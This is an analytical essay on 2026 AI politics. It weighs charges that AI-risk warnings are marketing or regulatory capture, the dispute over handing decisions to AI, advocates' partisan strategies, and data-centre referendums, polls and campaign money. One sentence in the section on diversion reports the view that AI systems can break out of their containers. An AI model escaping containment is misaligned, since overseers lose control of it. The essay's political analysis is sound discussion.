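A company that says its product might end humanity is also telling customers that the product is very powerful. In September, people on both the left and the right accused AI companies of marketing their products this way. Alexander summarises the accusation as the claim that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to help run a business. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* made a related argument earlier, that work presented as preventing extinction is really about "building a product that people will pay for".

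Alexander replies by pointing to people with nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey, Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award with Yann LeCun, began campaigning about AI's dangers in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Other people have risked money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo could have lost $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it.

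This makes it very unlikely that marketing departments invented the fear. But Alexander also claims that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders, and a list of names can't establish that. A proper test would compare the answers of industry and academic researchers in the same survey. Several of the people who resigned belong to the same small community, so they probably influenced one another.

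People at an AI company can believe their own warnings and still use them to advertise, just as a winemaker can love her wine and praise it to sell more. To show that companies use warnings to advertise, critics would need evidence such as internal marketing plans. Researchers could also test whether warnings help sell a product by having business customers read a description with or without a warning, then say how much they would pay.

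The evidence so far suggests that the warnings are a risky form of advertising. In September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not try to list its shares in 2026 "given everything happening with safety", according to *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026). But Anthropic went public in November, two months after Dario Amodei's essay, so the warnings evidently did not deter all investors.

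### Diversion from present-day harms

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the diversion accusation with a parable about a country that pays no aviation engineers to study drones hitting passenger jets. It instead funds "Drone Safety Researchers", who study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Greenwood's complaint is about where money and expertise go, which is more serious than the claim that readers get distracted.

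Other such critics start from harms they can already see. The sociologist Alex Hanna told Hayes (2026), in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, that companies use AI "as a cudgel against the working class". Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, accepts that AI systems can break out of their containers, but thinks stories about rogue AI and superviruses mainly express fear and don't lead to realistic policy. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight AI copyright cases, so he has an interest in keeping attention on copying.

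This accusation comes mostly from the left. In the libertarian version, Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence would lead to bans on research, and that these bans would deprive the public of the technology it needs to defend itself against harmful uses of AI.

Alexander's points about sincerity don't rebut Greenwood's argument, because sincere people can also use up a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't rebut it either, since they tested readers' worries, not budgets. Whether Greenwood is right depends partly on what is limited. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 articles a month on AI, 10 of them about present-day harms. After a famous resignation it runs 50, 15 of them about present-day harms. Their share has fallen from 50% to 30%, but readers get five more of them. A legislative committee with ten hearing days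 a year can't add more, so a smaller share would mean fewer hearings on present-day harms.

Critics would have a strong case if the number of hearings, grants and regulatory staff devoted to present-day harms fell after September 2026 while the number devoted to catastrophe rose. They would still have to rule out other causes, such as the election.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.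 The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

The economic reasoning behind the accusation is sound. If complying with a law costs every developer $20 million a year, the cost is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $100 million. A large company could welcome such a law, despite disliking the paperwork, because it would burden smaller competitors more.

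David Sacks was no longer Trump's AI czar by September 2026, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm, should discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approval. The conservative site Townhall took up the argument in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Liability works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

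On the left, Wimbish and Dayen call the companies' plans to coordinate "cartelization". They suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be how much money OpenAI and Anthropic were spending. Wimbish and Dayen would rather the government used the laws it already has.

An invented example shows why a company might want an agreement before slowing down. The table gives the yearly profits of two rival AI companies, in billions of dollars.

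| What the companies do | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A slows, B races | 0 | 5 |
| A races, B slows | 5 | 0 |
| Both slow | 3 | 3 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by racing (2 instead of 0, or 5 instead of 3), and the same is true for B. Sacks is right that no law forces either company to race, but each would lose heavily by slowing alone. The example also supports Wimbish and Dayen, because both companies earn more if they both slow than if they both race. A company that feared extinction would ask for the same agreement as one that only wanted to save money, so asking for it isn't evidence of either motive.

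A company's motives are easier to judge from the terms it will accept. A company that mainly cares about safety should accept intrusive inspection, exemptions for small competitors, and a slowdown that leaves it with less profit than racing would. Amodei has made a substantive offer on inspection. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his plan would give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it.

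Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is holding back its models. According to Hashim, the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was also weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Legum's criticism suggests rules so light that large companies would hardly notice them. Sacks alleges nearly the opposite, that Anthropic wants rules too heavy for startups to bear. Light rules can also be a form of capture if they take the place of stronger ones.

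The state laws passed so far look fairly light, and they don't fit Sacks's picture of a frenzy that crushes startups. The founder of Encode, an advocacy group that campaigned for the California and New York laws, conceded in an interview with Qureshi that many companies were already writing the safety plans those laws require. The founder thinks the real gain is that states are building the capacity to regulate.

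The companies also do not behave as if they share one plan. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network which holds that regulation protects established companies and helps China. However, the network also wants one federal law to override state laws, which would suit a large company too.

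Alexander's historical evidence is strongest here. In October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion of how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations would cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Platformer notes that Altman, too, called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, the year OpenAI began.

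Amodei wanted rival companies to cooperate nine years before critics called the idea a cartel, which is good evidence that he didn't invent the danger to protect Anthropic. But an agreement between competitors can raise prices or shut out newcomers whatever its purpose, and a person's reasons can change once he runs a valuable company.

Several critics accept that the fear is sincere and think its sincerity makes it more dangerous. Reason describes an "almost religious belief" in superintelligence that leads both company leaders and their critics towards an unaccountable monopoly. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) accept that both companies' founders feared unrestrained corporate AI, but think market incentives turned the companies into what their founders had feared.

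The most pointed criticism of this kind comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who counts Alexander among his heroes. Alexander wants to leave room for a strategy in which the more responsible companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it as late as possible. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) argues that this is in practice the same as an openly domineering plan for America to win the race, because in both cases people who think they are the good guys conclude that they should accelerate. Critics who argue this way would need to see Amodei's company give up some of its lead, and new evidence of his sincerity would not change their minds.

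### A wealthy and politically slanted network

On the right, the network accusation focuses on effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI safety. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* describes the movement's donors as Bay Area progressives and its policies as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". According to Dossier, conservatives would never trust such people, so the movement created Humans First, an organisation with a populist style, to reach conservatives. From the New World names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried as major backers of the movement, which it says absorbed ordinary partisan politics during the fight over California's SB 1047.

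Left-wing critics are more likely to object that the network is close to AI companies. The philosopher Émile Torres, quoted in *Reason*, thinks the companies and the people who predict doom share a philosophy and quarrel over small differences. Some insiders partly agree. *What just happened?*, an essay from within the AI safety community, criticises the community for rarely challenging AI companies until recently.

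Johnston replies that the accusation also fits many of the accusers, as his analysis of posts on X showed. That is a fair point, but both sides are well funded and both can be misleading. He also points out that in July 2026, two months before the public dispute, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed the idea of pacing development.

Donors' money matters here only if it changes what the advocates say. If the right-wing version were correct, groups funded by effective altruists should be pressing for controls on speech. The main bills they have argued over in Congress cover the testing and release of AI models and liability for harm the models cause, which counts against Dossier's description. The left-wing version implies that the same groups should go easy on AI companies. That fits the community's earlier reluctance to criticise those companies better than it fits events in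 the autumn of 2026, when advocates publicly attacked Anthropic's bill.

With complete donor lists, researchers could test this better by comparing the positions of groups with and without this funding. They could also count the active members of Humans First and its small donations to see whether it has support of its own. Neither test would prove anything about the danger of AI.

### The November quarrel over handing decisions to AI

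In November 2026, a question about how to use very capable AI safely became a dispute about human freedom. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that if self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, people should drive less for safety's sake, and that the same might apply to medicine or disaster prevention.

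Mills collected earlier remarks by Amodei:

- In February 2026 he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.
- That month he also said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy, if adversaries used them first.
- In 2024 he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

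He had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Leaders of rival companies had already spoken out, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worried that talk of handing decisions to AI would add to the public backlash.

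Amodei answered the same day, a week after Anthropic went public. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, sided with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

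Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is useful. Dana, the bookkeeper from Ohio, might happily let AI decide which invoices to query and still object to AI deciding how much tax everyone pays. The distinction deals with most of the remarks Mills collected, but not easily with the one about distributing resources, which looks more like governing than a task. Amodei had offered that arrangement only as one possible future, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply didn't discuss his earlier remarks.

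The quarrel also mixed predictions with recommendations. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that many people in AI safety expect a handover, but that they "don't always think it's good". Someone who predicts that people will lose control, and works to prevent it, can easily sound as if they want it to happen. Most of the people making the political attack were competitors, and the politician who joined in was a Democrat. Safety positions can therefore become political without splitting the public by party.

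### Allying with populist anger at companies

Safety advocates disagree among themselves about whom to work with. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) argues for working with the populist left. The essay appeared in November on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety advocates write. Its author ran the general election campaign of Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and now advises Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for AI rules.

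Its central argument is that any rule that meaningfully reduces the risk of extinction, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also reduce the profits of the companies it restrains. On this view, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will be an ally when it matters, and Anthropic's reputation as the good company may be just branding. The labour movement and the populist left, by contrast, have long experience of fighting corporate power and a popular message. Rules on jobs or chatbots in schools would also weaken the companies, so people worried about present-day harms and people worried about extinction have the same opponent.

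In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) challenges safety advocates from the left. He argues that if they really believe humanity might die, they should accept policies they would otherwise dislike, just as a cancer patient accepts chemotherapy despite its side effects. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action has already begun warning candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they don't commit to safety rules.

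The argument about profit doesn't work in reverse. Even if every rule that reduces extinction risk costs companies money, many rules that cost them money do nothing to reduce that risk. Doctors accept the side effects of chemotherapy because it shrinks tumours, so Hauser's comparison applies only to policies that would reduce the danger.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht fears that a mass movement would settle on crude demands and that people would see it as fake because wealthy donors had paid for it. He later cited as an example the campaign against a draft federal bill that offered real safety gains but would have overridden many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements against the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements linked the override to murders and school shootings and didn't mention the draft's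 safety merits. ARI could reply that strong state laws were worth more than the draft. By December, Trahan's revised bill no longer overrode stronger state laws.

Anger can also go further than campaigners want. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes strangers online cheering after violence aimed at Altman's home, which people in the AI world condemned. The article still argues for a broader movement, because advocates who worked behind the scenes had left a gap for others to fill.

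### Welcoming partisan support

Some advocates think the fear of polarisation is a mistake. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a LessWrong post by garrison (2026), argues that adopting a popular issue makes a politician look better without making the issue look worse. It gives several examples. Trump backed down on tariffs, and on what the post calls the occupation of Minneapolis, after intense criticism from his opponents. Republican attacks on President Biden's border policy didn't make him want a looser one. When Senator Bernie Sanders opposed a network of surveillance cameras, many right-wingers said they disliked him but agreed.

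On this view, partisan groups are valuable because they have large audiences and can make AI a more prominent issue, which might influence Trump. The post also recommends funding right-wing groups, noting that corporations give to both parties and neither refuses the money.

These examples show that partisan criticism can work, but they include only cases that fit the argument. Party conflict over climate change has lasted for decades even though many climate measures are popular. National support figures can also hide a fall in support within one party. Suppose 75% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans support a safety law, and a Democratic campaign moves the figures to 87% and 49%. With equal numbers in each party, overall support stays at 68%, but Republican lawmakers now represent voters who mostly don't support the law.

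Nobody has measured whether AI would follow this pattern. The speeches in Battiston and colleagues' petition experiment came from a politician without a party, so the experiment can't settle the question.

### Staying non-partisan

The best argument for staying non-partisan is that advocates need Republicans to pass a law, whether or not Trump signs it. Without his signature, a bill needs two-thirds of both chambers of Congress, so even a party with 55 of the 100 senators would need 12 from the other side. Most Republican voters put safety first when asked in September.

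A reader commenting on Transformer warns that tactics borrowed from the left could make the effort to stop the AI race partisan, and suggests talking to the populist right about its own concerns, such as people depending on government payments with no way to improve their lives through work. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* identifies possible allies ranging from Sanders to Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor.

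Advocates who want to keep a favoured company in the lead have another reason to avoid populist campaigns, since those campaigns treat every AI company as an opponent. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, describe an ongoing dispute between advocates trying to persuade developers to stop and others trying to keep the most responsible developers ahead.

The most concrete evidence that a direct, non-partisan approach can win support comes from the campaign group ControlAI, which emails British lawmakers, briefs them on extinction risk and asks for their backing. According to *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026), it had briefed more than 150 lawmakers by February 2026 and won the support of 112. The rate is impressive, even though lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than the rest. But lawmakers risk little by supporting a campaign,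 and none of the 112 had to defy a party leader who had called the danger a hoax.

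## Voting, campaign spending and opposition to data centres

In November 2026, Americans cast about 260,000 votes on data centres, the huge halls of computers that train AI models and answer users' requests. Few Americans have had the chance to vote on AI itself. Residents can oppose a data centre through zoning rules, permits and local referendums, none of which apply to the release of a model.

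### What polls find about data centres

Opposition to local data centres rose during 2026. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March, nearly half of Americans opposed having one in their area and 21% were in favour, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. Roytburg reports that 61% were opposed in a later Annenberg survey, including 54% of Republicans. Annenberg questioned mostly the same people both times, so many of them must have changed their minds.

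Gallup found in March that seven in ten people opposed data centres, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. Annenberg's spring poll found "nearly half" opposed, and the difference probably comes from people without a firm view. About 30% of Annenberg's respondents took neither side. If "nearly half" means 48%, opponents made up 48/(48 + 21), or 70%, of those who took a side, the same as in Gallup's poll.

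Poll answers also depend on where the data centre would be. In a Stockton University poll described in Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. National opposition was higher in the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. About two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own community, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

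More Democrats than Republicans oppose data centres, but about half or more of Republicans oppose them too. A University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults in August found 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans against a local data centre, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. The CBS News exit poll in November found 87% and 62%. A September poll put Republican opposition at 47%, but chance could explain why this is lower than August's figure. If each poll included about 350 Republicans, as is typical, the margin of error on the difference between them is 7 or 8 points.

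### Local votes

On 3 November, voters sided with restricting data centres in 46 of the 47 local measures that Lundry tracked. Ballotpedia counted 41 measures, with restriction winning 40. Ohio held 21 of the local referendums. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn four rezonings that the city council had approved for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

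The table shows Lundry's averages for 46 of the measures. The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required a developer seeking a tax break to post a bond, and passed with 87% of the vote.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on wanting data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
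| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

Restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters voted against requiring an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved.

Most of these towns voted because residents or officials were already worried about a data centre, and places that welcomed one had little reason to hold a referendum. The results are therefore good evidence of how strongly people object when a project is nearby, but they can't show how the average American town would vote.

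In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

### Blocked projects and moratoriums

The research initiative Data Center Watch keeps the best running count of disrupted projects. Its *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. In the next quarter the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*. Data Center Watch had called the first quarter a structural shift rather than a temporary spike, but the 40% fall in the number of projects makes that less certain.

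*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports an estimated $64 billion in halted investment for the third quarter. This figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones, because delayed projects, unlike cancelled ones, may still open a few months late. Local opposition may not be the only reason a project failed, since developers can also lose their financing or power supply.

Legislators from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums on data centres in 14 states early in the year, and Maine's came within one House vote of passing. In July, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

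### Greg Abbott's reversal in Texas

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, signed a 20-year tax exemption for large data centres in 2015 and called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025. But in June 2026, as rural communities complained about power and water, he proposed ending the exemption and banning AI data centres from rural neighbourhoods.

In August Texas Governor Abbott paused approvals for large new data centres and ordered an audit of every one seeking a connection to the electricity grid. His stated reason was the reliability of the power supply (KSL, *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*). KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that the order could delay about 300 projects but does not cover many others. In September he extended the pause to environmental permits. Cobler's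 *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026) describes this as the latest of several escalating steps before the election.

*Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause* (Jones, 2026) reports that President Trump called the August pause a mistake and that Abbott defended it. Roytburg reports that Trump has also argued that communities which resist data centres will end up "backwards and poor". A Republican governor therefore did not follow a clear cue from the president when voters in his state were objecting.

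Abbott lost the election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted for months that he would lift the pause afterwards. Ten days after the vote, his office told the state's environmental agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, although the operator did not plan to publish its findings until 10 December. The timing suggests that Abbott was responding mainly to the campaign, but 93% of the projects in the audit had replied by then.

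### Electricity bills, water and distrust of AI

People give practical reasons for opposing data centres more often than they mention AI. In October TrueDot.ai asked 1,952 registered voters what worried them about data centres. The most common answer was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer voters to worry about electricity bills rather than the dangers of its products. But the University of Massachusetts researchers also heard practical objections when they let people answer in their own words, with 28% raising environmental damage and 15% raising noise or other effects on their quality of life.

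The Stockton poll offers stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on people's explanations for their opposition. Someone who objects to AI itself has the same reason to oppose a data centre wherever it is. But opposition was 25 points higher for a data centre in the voter's own town than for data centres nationally, so much of the local opposition must come from local effects.

In the ABC poll, 66% of adults oppose new data centres and 57% think AI is bad for society. At least 9% therefore oppose new data centres without thinking AI is bad for society, and the true share could be much larger.

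Distrust of AI may still make people less willing to put up with the drawbacks of a nearby data centre. A resident who loves chatbots might accept noise from the building that runs them, while one who expects to lose her job to a chatbot might not. Researchers could separate distrust of AI from worry about bills by describing the same building to randomly assigned groups as either a centre for AI or storage for hospital records, with or without a guarantee that household bills won't rise.

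Some of the anger is about who makes the decision. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves. Hinojosa appealed to a similar feeling after her victory when she told CNN, "I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas."

### Whether local opposition helps safety laws

Opposing a data centre doesn't necessarily lead people to support AI safety laws. Dana, the bookkeeper from Ohio, might vote to keep one out of her town because she expects it to raise her electricity bill. If the developer paid for its own power plant, she would no longer object, even though no AI model would be safer.

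Politicians have responded to this opposition mostly with policies about the data centres themselves. Hinojosa wants union labour, an end to subsidies and secrecy agreements, protection from higher bills, and a say for communities in where data centres go, none of which would affect how companies test their models.

The local votes also give safety advocates some reason for caution. Voters overwhelmingly rejected specific data centres, but the five measures that set procedural rules won only a slim majority on average. Many AI safety laws also consist of procedures, such as audits, incident reports and outside evaluations. However, the five measures are weak evidence about support for such laws, because most were about zoning or development in general and may have put off people who dislike restrictions on land use.

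Annenberg asked the same people about data centres and about government regulation of AI, so it could check whether opponents of data centres want more regulation than supporters do, and whether this holds within each party. The University of Massachusetts researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to regulate AI. They could be right even if most opponents care only about electricity bills, because politicians may see the vote as a broader backlash against the industry.

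### Campaign money for and against regulation

Super PACs on both sides of the argument over AI regulation spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, funded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, wants light regulation. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

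The biggest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected safety laws.

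In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either side lost, but Republicans did badly across the country, so these defeats are weak evidence that AI money repelled voters.

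The groups' overall win rates are even less informative. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that political groups can raise their win rates by supporting candidates who are already certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats.

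*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side supported by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result. Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the combined total, so this finding is mainly about them. The AI industry seems to have concluded that its approach was failing. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

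None of these totals measures the use of AI to make advertisements, which is different from campaigning about AI. A candidate can use an image generator for an advertisement about grocery prices, or hire a film crew for one attacking data centres. Jungherr and colleagues' experiments on deceptive videos concern the use of AI to make campaign material, so they can't show how voters react to a candidate's position on AI regulation.

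### How much AI affected the midterms

Democrats who campaigned against data centres won several prominent races besides Hinojosa's in Texas. Keisha Lance Bottoms was elected governor of Georgia after calling for a statewide pause. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after running advertisements that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". Democrats also took control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

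Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats. But estimates of how many voters cared about the issue vary widely, as the table shows.

| Survey | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, October | Data centres influenced vote "a lot" or "some", asked directly | 57% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres a crucial or major factor | 56% |
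| TrueDot, October | Influenced vote "a lot" or "some", after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres "crucial" | about 25% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centres the most important issue in their vote | 3% |

TrueDot randomly assigned respondents to the two versions of the question about influence, so the 24-point difference comes from the wording. With about 976 people in each half, the margin of error is a little over 4 points. Many people will say an issue had some influence on them when a pollster assumes it did, but will say it had none when that answer is easy to give. The NBC exit poll also combined AI with data centres, and far more voters named government corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%) as crucial or major factors than named AI and data centres.

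Voters who say an issue influenced their vote might have voted the same way without it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* says opposition to data centres benefited Democrats because most opponents voted for them. But the same pattern would appear if nobody had changed their vote. Suppose 38% of voters were Democrats, 33% Republicans and 29% independents, which fits the 76% opposition in the CBS poll. If everyone voted for their own party and independents split evenly, Democrats would still win 58% of opponents, because more Democrats than Republicans oppose data centres. CBS also found that Republicans who opposed data centres mostly voted Republican.

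A small effect could still have decided a close race. If one in ten of the 33% in TrueDot's survey had switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would have moved by 6.6 points, more than Brown's lead in Ohio. If one in 50 had switched, it would have moved by 1.3 points. No exit poll in the table can distinguish between these possibilities.

Both sides also cite evidence that is weaker than it looks. The campaign group Climate Power publicised a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That advantage doesn't show that the issue won Democrats votes, particularly in a year when they did well generally.

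Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The article suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the advertisements no longer set Democrats apart. Campaigns may also have run these advertisements mainly in seats that were hard to win.

A better study would compare voters near proposed data centres with similar voters farther away, and measure how each group's vote changed from the previous election. If Republicans lost more support near the proposed sites, and had not already been losing support there, the data centre proposals would be a likely cause.

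### Protests, boycotts and violence

Organised opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports 833 opposition groups in 49 states, about twice as many as before. A group might have ten members or several thousand, so the count doesn't measure how many Americans take part.

There is little sign of an effective boycott of AI itself. Chatbot use kept rising while large majorities remained wary of AI, and a large boycott would probably have prevented that rise. Some people may refuse to use AI on principle, but surveys of use can't distinguish them from people who have no need for it.

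Attacks like the one aimed at Sam Altman's home are serious, but they can't show how widespread anger at AI companies is, because a few people can commit them whether or not the public is becoming angrier.

### Where behaviour and polls disagree

Across the 47 local measures, 73% of votes went to restricting data centres, close to the 76% in the exit polls who opposed one in their community. People evidently mean what they tell pollsters about data centres, at least where a project is close enough to worry them.

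Political behaviour shows that AI matters more in politics than answers to open questions suggest. Only 3% of voters called data centres their most important issue, yet Abbott abandoned a policy he had supported for a decade. A politician may respond to a large majority even if few people put the issue first, because opposing that majority would win few votes.

Republicans who opposed data centres still mostly voted Republican, so polls of opposition alone exaggerate its power to change elections. None of the 47 measures was about the safety of AI models. A referendum on testing or licensing AI models, with both sides campaigning, would show whether the large majorities for safety laws in polls hold up once voters have heard arguments about the laws' costs.
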